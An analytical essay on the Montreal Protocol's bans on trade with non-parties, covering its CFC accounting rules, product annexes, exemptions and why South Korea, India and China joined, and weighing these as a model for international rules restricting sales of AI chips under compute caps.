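# The Montreal Protocol's Trade Bans on Non-Parties as a Model for AI Chip Supply Rules

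## The ozone treaty, AI chips and states outside an agreement

Under the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, states cut and later almost ended their production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed the treaty in September 1987, it took effect in January 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. It forbids members to trade in those chemicals with non-members. Some proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence contain a similar rule, under which only members could buy AI chips, the specialised processors needed to build the largest AI models.

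### CFCs and the limits of 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the most important of the chemicals. They are cheap to make, non-toxic, non-flammable and very stable. By the 1980s manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel the contents of spray cans and form the bubbles in insulating foam, and electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with them. The OECD's review *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that American companies sold a little over $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, while more than $128 billion worth of installed equipment relied on them.

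CFCs were useful because they are stable, but this also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain of reactions. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed this mechanism in 1974. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so when it thins, people get more skin cancers and cataracts and crops grow less well. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, and this was the most important fact for treaty design. A state could not protect its own sky by cutting only its own emissions, and it benefited from other states' cuts whether or not it made any.

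The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the text as governments first agreed it. Its annex lists eight "controlled substances": five CFCs and three halons (chemicals for putting out fires). Each party (a state that had agreed to be bound) had to hold its CFCs at their 1986 level from the middle of 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Parties only had to hold halons at their 1986 level. Later meetings tightened these limits a great deal, and developed countries had to phase out CFCs completely by the end of 1995, with a few exceptions for essential uses.

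The limits applied to two quantities, production and consumption. Consumption here has nothing to do with how many spray cans people empty in a year. It is a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a state that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has a consumption of 70. Each tonne is weighted by how much ozone the substance can destroy, with the common coolant CFC-11 set at 1. According to the OECD, negotiators argued over whether to limit production or consumption and settled on both, so that no region would gain an undue commercial advantage. But exports to a state outside the treaty were subtracted from the seller's consumption without being added to any other party's. From 1993, therefore, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If 30 of the 50 exported tonnes in the example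 went to non-parties, the state's consumption would rise from 70 to 100.

A state can be a party to the Protocol for one group of chemicals and a non-party for another, because new substances are added by amendment and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. By the autumn of 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol but only 72 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen amendment, so more than half of the Protocol's members were still non-parties for the chemicals that amendment added.

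Article 5 of the treaty gave developing countries later deadlines. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per head could delay each step by ten years, and its consumption could grow in the meantime as long as it stayed under that ceiling. In 1990 the parties also agreed on a Multilateral Fund to pay these "Article 5 countries" the extra costs of complying. The per-head ceiling allowed a country of one billion people to consume 300,000 tonnes a year. The United States consumed 364,000 tonnes in 1986, and China about 47,000. Poorer countries did little of the damage in 1987, but it mattered a great deal whether they joined the treaty because they could do much more damage as their consumption grew.

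### AI chips and compute caps

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of large AI models. Developers use these chips to train a model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers that make it up until it performs well, and then to run it. The usual standard for comparison is the H100, from the American company NVIDIA, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at about 20.2 million.

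An agreement about AI would count chips because the dangerous abilities that worry governments are hard to limit directly. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it, and by then it may be too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit capabilities but use computing power because it is the proxy available. Their draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI much more capable than people. Computing power is a practical proxy because AI chips are expensive and specialised, a leading developer needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Other ingredients of AI are far harder to control. For example, once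 a developer has published the numbers that make up a trained model, no treaty can prevent people from using it.

A compute cap is an agreed limit on computing power. It can apply to the total number of operations that go into training one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic), or to the speed of the hardware that somebody holds, counted in FLOP per second. The two are connected:

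total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training outright above a set amount of compute. The lowest limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times more. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

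A ban on chip sales would have to stop shipments of tens of thousands of chips to support the higher of those caps, but to support the lower one it would have to stop shipments that might fit in a few vans. If each H100 sustains about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer would need nearly 120,000 chips, worth over $3.5 billion at 2025 prices, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days. Scher and colleagues regard that speed as realistic but optimistic, since it assumes a lower numerical precision and half of the chip's top speed. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take about 120 chips and less than $4 million. Large sites are also much easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can detect, whereas one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and looks from outside like any other air-conditioned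 commercial unit.

Limits on AI computing also face a difficulty that the ozone parties did not have. A given amount of computing power goes further every year because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 destroyed as much ozone in 1997 as in 1987. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to come down to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to hold abilities where they were. Their draft therefore restricts some AI research too. If research went on freely, an outsider would need fewer chips each year, and a ban on sales would get harder to enforce even if the cap never changed.

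### The state outside

A cap on training compute binds only the states that accept it. If most countries agreed to forbid training above 10²⁵ FLOP, a country that had not agreed could import 100,000 chips, connect them in a few large buildings and let developers train whatever they liked. Under the treaty, such a country would be a non-party. It would also be a host state, meaning a state on whose territory the chips are installed, whoever owns or rents them. The distinction matters because the users need not live there. Companies already routinely rent computing power remotely, so a developer in a member state could in principle keep its offices at home and run the forbidden training abroad, unless its own government banned that too.

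Economists use the term "leakage" when controlled activity moves to states outside an agreement and undoes part of its effect. Belfield calls a place that AI development could move to in this way a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and thinks that states with their own AI rules would not tolerate one because it would undercut their security and their industries. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol feared that a chemical company could close a CFC plant in a member state, open another in a non-party and ship the product back. Moving a chemical plant takes years, and the product then has to pass through customs. An AI developer can train a model abroad without moving any facility if the chips are already there, and can then send the finished model home over the internet.

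Even without any relocation, outsiders could overtake a small group of states that had paused AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that if both the United States and China paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and the gaps between countries have changed since, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures.

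How much leakage an agreement can tolerate depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Ozone loss was cumulative, so if outsiders emitted a tenth as much as the members had given up, they undid about a tenth of the benefit. Some feared dangers from AI, such as a gradual rise in cyberattacks, would behave similarly. But the draft by Scher and colleagues is about a single system that could escape human control and threaten everyone, and that danger would be as great if only one haven succeeded in building such a system as if ten did. The likelihood of such a system is disputed, whereas the chemistry of chlorine was no longer in dispute by the 1990s. Anyone who accepts the premise has to demand far more of a trade ban than the ozone parties did.

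### Denying supply and inducing membership

A ban on trade with non-parties can limit leakage directly by denying outsiders the goods, and it can also give them a reason to join. The OECD found both aims in the Montreal Protocol, whose bans were meant to encourage every state to take part and to discourage industry from moving to any that did not. Both aims also appear in the writing on AI chips, where the usual model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without international safeguards. Belfield would allow only states that comply with the safeguards of an international AI agency to import advanced chips, and counts continued access as a reason to take part. Scher and colleagues would have members presume against any sale to a non-party, and note that the right to own and make chips would be an incentive to join.

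The two jobs can succeed or fail separately, so denying supply can work even if no other state joins. It requires that outsiders cannot make the goods, smuggle them in or manage with what they already have. The last condition is a particular problem for chips, because a ban on sales does not affect those already installed. Belfield answers that chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation soon falls behind the next and a company that cannot buy new ones can no longer compete. That is a good answer if the aim is to keep outsiders from leading, but it is weaker if the aim is to keep them below a fixed cap, because a warehouse of old chips can still perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP given enough time.

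A trade ban induces a state to join a treaty only if its government values the goods more than its freedom from the treaty's limits and believes that signing will open the supply. An embargo on a rival with no offer of membership can therefore deny supply but cannot induce the rival to join. Members of the Montreal Protocol were giving up CFCs themselves, so a state that joined mainly gained time to phase the chemicals out in stages, whereas an outsider would lose them all at once. Under an AI agreement, members would keep buying and using chips, within limits, for as long as they stayed. The reward for joining therefore looks larger than under the Protocol, but so does the burden if members must allow foreign inspectors into their data centres.

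A ban on trade with non-parties can encourage states to join a treaty and deny supplies to those that don't, and at best these effects reinforce each other. Every state that joins shrinks the market left to those outside, which gives them more reason to join, and once nearly every state has joined, the ban applies to hardly any. The OECD saw this happen with the ozone treaty. But denying supplies can also discourage states from joining. Belfield concedes that a state that cannot buy chips has a motive to smuggle them, look for training methods that need fewer of them and build its own industry. Once it has built that industry, it no longer has much to gain from signing.

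Whether the ban denied supply to outsiders and whether it brought states into the agreement are questions that need different evidence. The first depends on how much reached outsiders despite the ban. The ozone record is less help here than its reputation suggests. The OECD found very few documented cases of CFC plants moving to escape the rules, but so few states remained outside that there was hardly anywhere to move to, and the ban was only partly responsible for how few remained. To tell whether the ban brought states in, we need to know why particular governments signed, and they had money, technology and public opinion to consider as well as trade.

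A handful of states control the companies and machines currently needed to make advanced AI chips in quantity. Almost every country wants these chips, so could those states use the supply to bring almost every country into an agreement, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs?

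## What Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol bans

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol began mainly as a ban on imports from non-parties, and the parties later widened it. A rule that kept AI chips from outsiders would instead be a ban on exports. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, in the wording that governments adopted in 1987, has eight short paragraphs. The current text from the Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, has twenty-six, most of which repeat the original bans for chemicals that later amendments added. All twenty-six concern trade with non-parties, while other articles govern trade between parties, now mainly through import and export licences.

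### Entry into force

Most deadlines in the 1987 text ran from the day the Protocol took effect. Under Article 16, that day would be 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified the Protocol and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of controlled substances in 1986. The Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, also had to be in force. If governments had not met these conditions by then, the Protocol would take effect ninety days after they did. A rule that a treaty takes effect only once enough states have joined is called a minimum participation clause.

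The share of consumption mattered more than the number of states. Eleven small countries could not have brought the treaty into force, because the ratifying states had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption. This kept a small group from having to ban trade with most of the world market. It also meant that states with more than a third of consumption could have delayed the treaty by not ratifying, but enough governments ratified in time.

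Amendments were easier to bring into force, as the OECD notes that those of the 1990s needed only twenty ratifications. The London Amendment of 1990 took effect in August 1992. A year later, its parties had to stop trading the chemicals it added with any state that had not ratified it, even if that state was a party to the Protocol itself. In the autumn of 1997, 47 of the Protocol's 163 members had still not ratified the amendment.

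### Imports and exports of the chemicals

Paragraph 1 required each party to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within a year, by 1 January 1990. From then on, a CFC factory in a non-party country could not lawfully sell to customers in countries that had joined the treaty.

The export ban started later and covered fewer parties than the import ban. Paragraph 2 of the 1987 text barred only developing parties (the Article 5 countries) from exporting to non-parties, starting on 1 January 1993. Developed parties faced no export ban, only the accounting rule explained in the next part. The London Amendment extended the ban to every party and kept the same starting date.

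For three years, therefore, non-parties could buy CFCs from parties but could not sell CFCs to them. Those that made CFCs for export lost these buyers in 1990, while those that only used CFCs could keep importing them until 1993, although they had known since the London meeting that this supply would end.

For the chemicals that they added later, the parties started both bans together.

| Chemicals | Ban on imports from non-parties | Ban on exports to non-parties |
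|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs (bromine compounds with no identified uses) | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide (a pesticide and fumigant) | Within a year of the 1997 amendment taking effect | Same |
| HCFCs (temporary substitutes for CFCs) | January 2004 | January 2004 |
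| Bromochloromethane | Within a year of the 1999 amendment taking effect | Same |
| HFCs | Deferred to 2033 | Deferred to 2033 |

The limits on a chemical could start years before the trade ban. Developed countries that had accepted the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment had to freeze their HCFC consumption from 1996, but the ban on trading HCFCs with non-parties began in 2004.

### How sales to outsiders used up an exporter's limit

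The negotiators of 1987 limited developed countries' exports to non-parties through the way consumption is calculated. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* bars a party from subtracting these exports from its consumption after 1992, so they count toward its own consumption limit, along with what its domestic customers use.

Suppose a developed party made 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, imported none and exported 30, so its consumption was 70 tonnes. Under the 1987 schedule, it could produce 80 tonnes a year from July 1993 and consume 56, leaving aside a small extra allowance for supplying developing parties. Suppose it also has a foreign customer for 24 tonnes.

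| Tonnes a year | Customer is a party | Customer is a non-party | Customer is a non-party, and the exporter cuts output to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 80 | 80 | 56 |
| Exports | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Left for users at home | 56 | 56 | 32 |
| Consumption as the treaty counts it | 56 | 80 | 56 |
| Consumption limit | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The exporter is exactly at its limit if the customer's country is a party, but 24 tonnes over if it is not. It can comply by making less, but then each tonne it ships to a non-party leaves one tonne less for its own refrigerator makers and foam factories. The next cut, in 1998, would lower the limit to 35 tonnes, and the same export would leave only 11 for users at home.

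The OECD explains that the rule was meant to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join. In the example, if the customer ratified, the exporter's own users would get 24 more tonnes a year, and the exporter's factory could go back to making 80 tonnes.

This pressure would have been weak on a developing exporter, which may be why the negotiators banned its sales to non-parties outright. The per-head ceiling for Article 5 countries allowed a country of 50 million people to consume 15,000 tonnes a year. If its own users needed 3,000 tonnes, it could have exported another 11,000 to non-parties and stayed under the ceiling, even with those exports counted as consumption.

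Once the limit for developed parties reached zero in 1996, the counting rule would have amounted to a ban on exports to non-parties anyway. Developed parties could still make some CFCs for the basic needs of developing parties, because they could subtract those exports, but selling one tonne to a non-party would have broken the limit. The London Amendment banned exports to non-parties sooner. For states that had ratified it, the ban began on the same day as the counting rule, so the rule applied without the ban only to developed parties that were slow to ratify. The counting rule remains in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's current text of Article 3.

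### Products

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* does not count a chemical inside a manufactured product as a controlled substance, unless the product is just a container for transporting or storing it. The bans in paragraphs 1 and 2 therefore cover a cylinder of coolant but not a refrigerator or air conditioner that contains CFCs. Without a further rule, a non-party could have put its CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans and sold those to members.

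Paragraph 3 closed this gap. It required the parties to list products that contain the main CFCs and halons and then to ban imports of them from non-parties. The list became Annex D of the treaty and has six categories:

- air conditioners for cars and trucks
- refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps for homes and businesses
- aerosol products, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
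- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, the part-made plastics from which factories produce foam

Annex D took effect in May 1992, and parties then had a year to impose the ban. A party that objected to the annex did not have to apply it. Paragraph 3 covers only imports, so it does not stop a party from selling a CFC refrigerator to a non-party. In 1997, African governments complained that imported used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on old technology. The parties recommended controls on this trade but did not require them.

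The parties never drew up product lists for the chemicals added in 1990 or for HBFCs. According to the OECD, they judged that the lists were not worth the effort because the phase-out of the chemicals would have overtaken any import ban and the main producers had joined by then. Article 4 has no clause on products for HCFCs, methyl bromide or HFCs.

Paragraph 4 could have had a much larger effect. It gave the parties five years to determine whether they could ban or restrict imports from non-parties of products made with controlled substances but not containing them. In 1987 this covered a huge range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The OECD cites an estimate that goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year in the United States, more than fifty times what companies earned from the chemicals themselves. A country that cleaned its circuit boards with CFCs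 might have had far more to lose from a ban on selling electronics than from a ban on selling CFCs.

The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, studied the idea in 1993 and advised against it. Laboratories could detect traces of the chemical in some goods, but only at great expense. Other goods, including electronics that a factory had washed in CFC solvent, contained no traces to detect. The panel concluded that the cost of testing far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties agreed at their meeting in Bangkok that year, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* records their finding that such a ban was "not feasible" at that stage. They asked the panel to review the matter at regular intervals, but the OECD thought they were unlikely ever to take it up again.

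Banning goods made with CFCs was difficult because customs officers could not tell from a product how a factory had made it. The parties could have avoided testing products by banning whole classes of goods from non-parties, but this would have punished manufacturers that had already given up CFCs. Until 1993, though, electronics exporters outside the treaty could not be sure that the parties would keep allowing their goods in.

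### Technology, subsidies and credit

A non-party that cannot buy a chemical may try to make it, and Article 4 does much less to prevent this than to prevent trade. Paragraph 5 of the 1987 text only required parties to "discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for making and using controlled substances. Parties now undertake to do so "to the fullest practicable extent", which is firmer but still not a ban. A company could sell a complete CFC plant to a non-party without putting its government in breach of the treaty, as long as the government had tried to discourage the sale.

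Paragraph 6 is more definite because it concerns public money. Parties must not provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance programmes for exports that would help non-parties produce controlled substances. This would have affected buyers that needed export credit from the seller's government to pay for a plant, but not buyers with their own money. The ban does not apply to existing programmes.

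Paragraph 7 exempts technology from both rules if it contains, recovers, recycles or destroys the chemicals, reduces emissions in other ways or promotes the development of alternatives. Parties may sell and even subsidise such technology, so they could help a non-party give up CFCs without helping it make more of them. The distinction became less clear when the parties also put HCFCs under control, because industry had adopted them as alternatives to CFCs.

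### Outsiders that comply

Under paragraph 8, a state could avoid the bans without joining the treaty. The parties may permit trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and with Article 4, and if it has reported the data that members report. To comply with Article 4, the non-party must itself refuse to trade with other non-parties, which prevents them from using it to get around the bans. The bans therefore depend on a state's conduct as well as its membership, which is also relevant to whether they are compatible with trade law.

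The 1987 wording allowed parties only to import from such a state. The current wording also covers exports, a change that became necessary once the London Amendment banned all parties from exporting to non-parties.

A non-party that complied could trade with parties, but it had no vote when they tightened the limits and no claim on the Multilateral Fund. Paragraph 8 also refers to the main limits in Article 2 and not to the later deadlines that Article 5 gives developing countries, so as worded it held a developing country to a stricter standard outside the treaty than inside it. In 1992 that standard only required a country to keep its consumption of the main CFCs at or below the 1986 level, but from 1994 it required a cut to a quarter of that level.

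States began to use the exemption as the export ban approached. In 1992 the parties exempted Colombia for the period from 1 January 1993 until the treaty took effect there (*Decision IV/17B*). They also offered a provisional exemption from the export bans to other non-parties that declared full compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993 (*Decision IV/17C*). Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the treaty's Implementation Committee considered data from 22 states that wanted the exemption and accepted 13.

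The parties reviewed these exemptions in 1993. In *Decision V/3*, they confirmed that the bans applied to non-parties in general and extended the provisional exemption for only four states: Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey. All four had reported full compliance for 1992 and asked for time to finish ratifying the London Amendment, and each had to prove its compliance again for 1993. A year later, in *Decision VI/4*, the parties considered only Poland and Turkey, which both intended to ratify in 1995, and required them to submit data again.

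The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later decisions on Belgium, Portugal and Tajikistan, among others. Colombia and the four states of 1993 were all on their way to ratifying, so the exemption gave them a grace period rather than a lasting alternative to membership.

### Members that count as outsiders

The 1987 text had a single list of chemicals, so it did not need to define a non-party. Under paragraph 9, which was added later, a state can be a party for some chemicals and a non-party for others, depending on whether it has accepted the control measures in effect for each chemical.

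This test was ambiguous for HCFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 limited their consumption. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 limited their production and banned trade in them with non-parties from January 2004. A state that had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment had therefore accepted limits on consumption but not on production. Developing countries posed a further problem, because no HCFC limits would apply to them until 2016, whatever they ratified.

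In 2003, the parties agreed in *Decision XV/3* on a single reading of who counted as a non-party for HCFCs. Developed states had to accept both the Copenhagen and Beijing Amendments or lose their HCFC trade with parties. States that had not yet done so could keep trading until the end of the 2005 meeting if, by 31 March 2004, they gave notice that they intended to ratify the Beijing Amendment and certified that they were keeping to the Copenhagen limits. Developing countries would not count as non-parties for HCFCs until 2016. When the parties later brought the first HCFC limits for these countries forward to 2013, they also brought the trade ban forward, in *Decision XX/9*.

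In 2012 the parties used paragraph 8 again, in *Decision XXIV/2*, to exempt seven developing countries that were still ratifying the Beijing Amendment: Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua. The exemption began on 1 January 2013 and ended with that year's meeting, and any state that wanted more time had to apply again each year. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014), by March 2014 only Kazakhstan, Libya, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia had neither ratified the amendment nor obtained an exemption, so American companies could not trade HCFCs with them.

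The EPA counted Kazakhstan as a developing country, but the parties did not, so the HCFC ban had applied to it much earlier. Kazakhstan had joined the Protocol in 1998 and the London Amendment in 2001, but had ratified no later amendment by 2010. That year, in *Decision XXII/17*, the parties noted that Kazakhstan could not trade HCFCs with them because it had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, and urged it to ratify every amendment. It ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in June 2011 and the Beijing Amendment in September 2014.

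Kazakhstan evidently kept consuming HCFCs while it was a non-party for them. *Decision XXVI/13*, from 2014, lists its consumption, weighted by ozone damage, as 90.75 tonnes in 2011 and 83.32 tonnes in 2013, when its limit was 9.9 tonnes.

By the time of that decision, Kazakhstan had ratified the amendments that covered HCFCs, so its overuse was now a compliance matter under the treaty. It promised to cut its use to 9.9 tonnes in 2015 and to zero by 2020, except for servicing existing equipment. The parties warned that if it failed, they might use the measures in Article 4 to cut off its supply. They had already restricted the trade of another member, Russia. Victor notes that in 1995 Russia objected to sanctions on its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and argued that the parties should first have tried cautions and financial help.

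## Why South Korea, India and China joined

When the parties met in London in June 1990, the ban on importing CFCs from non-parties had applied for six months, and South Korea, India and China were still outside the treaty. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists them among 42 non-party states that sent delegations. The 60 parties already accounted for over 90 per cent of world production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, so India and China mattered mostly for their possible future use. All three countries made CFCs, which gave them some protection against losing foreign supplies. South Korea joined in 1992 and never drew on the Multilateral Fund, whereas India and China refused to join until the parties agreed to provide funding.

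### South Korea and its export markets

South Korea began making CFC-12, a refrigerant, in 1977, using a process developed by a Korean research institute. According to the OECD, domestic output of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 per cent of consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and the country could probably have become self-sufficient. Jha and Hoffmann's *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of country studies for the UN trade body UNCTAD, gives CFC tonnages that imply lower shares, about 32 and 43 per cent. By its figures, Korean output fell from about 8,200 tonnes in 1989 to 6,900 in 1990, and the domestic share rose only because imports fell by nearly half. The longer trend is clearer, with Korean plants supplying 15 per cent of the country's CFCs in 1986 and 84 per cent in 1994.

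A ban on selling CFCs to South Korea would therefore have done limited damage to its refrigerator factories. Electronics firms were more exposed because they cleaned components with CFC-113, and the UNCTAD figures show Korean production of only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

South Korea had far more to lose as an exporter. It sold $13.5 billion worth of electronics abroad in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were parties to the treaty. The Korean study in Jha and Hoffmann, written by the country's trade promotion agency, estimates that the Protocol affected about 42 per cent of electronics exports. It values the Korean market for CFCs at about $50 million a year. In 1995, the industries that depended on ozone-depleting chemicals exported goods worth $20.3 billion, roughly 400 times the value of the CFC market and about a sixth of all Korean exports.

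When South Korea joined in 1992, the parties had already agreed to ban imports of refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. They had not yet decided whether to ban goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, which included most electronics, and they rejected that ban in 1993. If the OECD is right that electronics exports weighed heavily in South Korea's decision, then much of the pressure to join came from a ban that the parties never adopted.

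Jha and Hoffmann see South Korea's late joining as a sign that trade measures mattered less than people sometimes argue, because a government so dependent on exports might have been expected to join sooner. The Korean study suggests that the country's own CFC production and its companies' worries about cost held it back. But the date is also consistent with a decision about trade, since the bans on selling CFCs to non-parties and on buying their refrigerators were both due to take effect in 1993. A government that cared only about the bans had little reason to join years earlier. South Korea also prepared before it joined, starting a research programme on substitutes in December 1990 and passing a law to control the chemicals in April 1991.

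South Korea joined on poor terms. It consumed 0.62 kilograms of controlled substances per head in 1992, about twice the ceiling for Article 5 countries, so it did not get their ten-year delay in meeting the deadlines and had to contribute to the Multilateral Fund. At the London meeting, a delegate from a developing non-party had complained that his country's consumption per head left it awkwardly placed between the rules for rich and poor countries. UNEP does not name the country, but South Korea fits the description. South Korea cut its consumption to 0.29 kilograms per head in 1993, and a year later the parties gave it the delay and excused it from contributing. In return, it accepted that it should not ask the Fund for money.

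Money therefore cannot explain why South Korea joined, so of the three countries it offers the best evidence that the bans pushed countries to join. The bans may not have been the only reason, though, because the Korean study suggests that the government also hoped for access to the technology for making substitutes. If so, it was disappointed, as Korean firms faced royalty demands so high that they saw them as a refusal to sell.

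Thailand is a useful comparison because it made no CFCs. About a fifth of its exports contained ozone-depleting chemicals or were made with them, and it bought the chemicals mostly from Western Europe, the United States and Japan. It joined in 1989, before the Fund existed, and the Thai study in Jha and Hoffmann concludes that fear of trade sanctions was the strongest incentive. South Korea and Thailand both had exporters to protect, but Thailand, which joined three years earlier, also stood to lose its entire supply of CFCs.

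### The terms set by India and China

India and China had less to fear from the bans. In 1989, China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). Most Indian firms that used CFCs bought them from Indian producers and sold their own products at home.

India and China also had a lot of bargaining power. More than a third of the world's people lived there, few of whom yet owned a refrigerator. India consumed only 2,390 tonnes of the main CFCs and halons in 1986, but the treaty's ceiling for developing countries allowed both countries to increase their consumption many times over. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 output of CFCs even if all four kept to the treaty's limits.

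At a conference in London in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund to help the country give up the chemicals. China wanted industrialised countries to pay for all of it and to supply substitutes free of charge. India objected partly on grounds of fairness, because developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88 per cent of its CFCs. Indian officials also feared coming to depend on foreign companies for the substitutes. Small and informal businesses accounted for about two-thirds of India's consumption, so the government was unsure how to find the users, let alone get them to stop.

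The parties accepted most of this in June 1990. They agreed that developed countries would meet the extra costs of compliance. Technology was more difficult. Chris Patten, the British environment secretary who had chaired the meeting, told Parliament a few days later that governments could not guarantee to transfer technology because they did not own it (Hansard, 1990). The agreement instead allowed a developing country to come back to the other parties if a lack of money or technology threatened its ability to comply. Patten added that the Indian and Chinese delegations had promised to recommend joining. China joined in 1991 and India in September 1992, although Pfluger says both signed in June 1990.

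The Indian study in Jha and Hoffmann, which draws on responses from 20 firms and on talks with officials, calls the prospect of money and technology the most significant reason for India's decision. It also points out that governments rarely admit to having joined a treaty under economic pressure, so the official explanation may leave something out. India did have some trade to protect:

- A CFC plant set up around the time of accession was meant to export about 70 per cent of its output, and no party could buy from it while India stayed outside.
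- Makers of fixed fire-fighting systems imported all of their halon 1301.
- Refrigeration companies had begun to export to Zambia, Indonesia and several countries in the Middle East.

A new CFC plant gave India a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. The treaty gave developing countries a long delay before they had to phase out CFCs, so Indian producers could expect to sell to other developing parties for years. Because of the ban on trade with non-parties, they could sell more CFCs during that time if India joined.

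China also had exporters, especially of refrigeration equipment, and wanted them to keep up with foreign competitors and continue trading with parties to the Protocol. Pfluger describes other motives inside the Chinese government. The environmental agency was short of money and influence, and would gain both by administering projects for the Fund. Chinese scientists pressed for action, and leading the negotiations over money gave China prestige. India's environment ministry, by contrast, expected the phase-out to be costly and unpopular.

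Pfluger concludes that India and China joined mainly because of the payments, though the threat of sanctions also helped. The order of events mostly fits this, since the trade bans were in the treaty from 1987 and neither country joined until the parties had agreed to pay. However, the London meeting also widened the export ban, so a country that joined afterwards could have been responding to that instead. The wider ban would have mattered much more to an importer such as Thailand than to India and China, which had their own CFC factories, so the payments better explain why those two joined.

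### The Multilateral Fund

The Fund covers only the extra costs of complying, which the treaty calls agreed incremental costs. For example, it can pay to convert a refrigerator factory to a substitute chemical, but not to build the factory. It also pays for training and for the government offices that run the phase-out. Developed countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its budget among members. An executive committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries approves the projects. If the committee has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other side.

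The parties started the Fund on an interim basis from 1 January 1991, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text of the decision. They set its budget for the first three years at $160 million and added $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had likewise told the London meeting that Britain would give at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. In December 1992 a British minister gave the Fund's total as $240 million (Hansard, 1992).

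This was far less than India thought it needed. In its plan, the Indian government estimated that its phase-out would cost $1.96 billion, but the Fund's committee never accepted that figure. Only about $15 million had reached projects in India by the end of 1997, and the committee had approved about $49 million by July 1998. India had joined relying on a promise of funding, and how much it would receive depended on what donors did over the following decades.

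The donors did keep paying. The Multilateral Fund's list of budgets shows $510 million for 1994–96, between $450 million and $573 million for each later three-year period until 2023, and a record $965 million for 2024–26. By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The Fund has supported projects in 144 developing countries.

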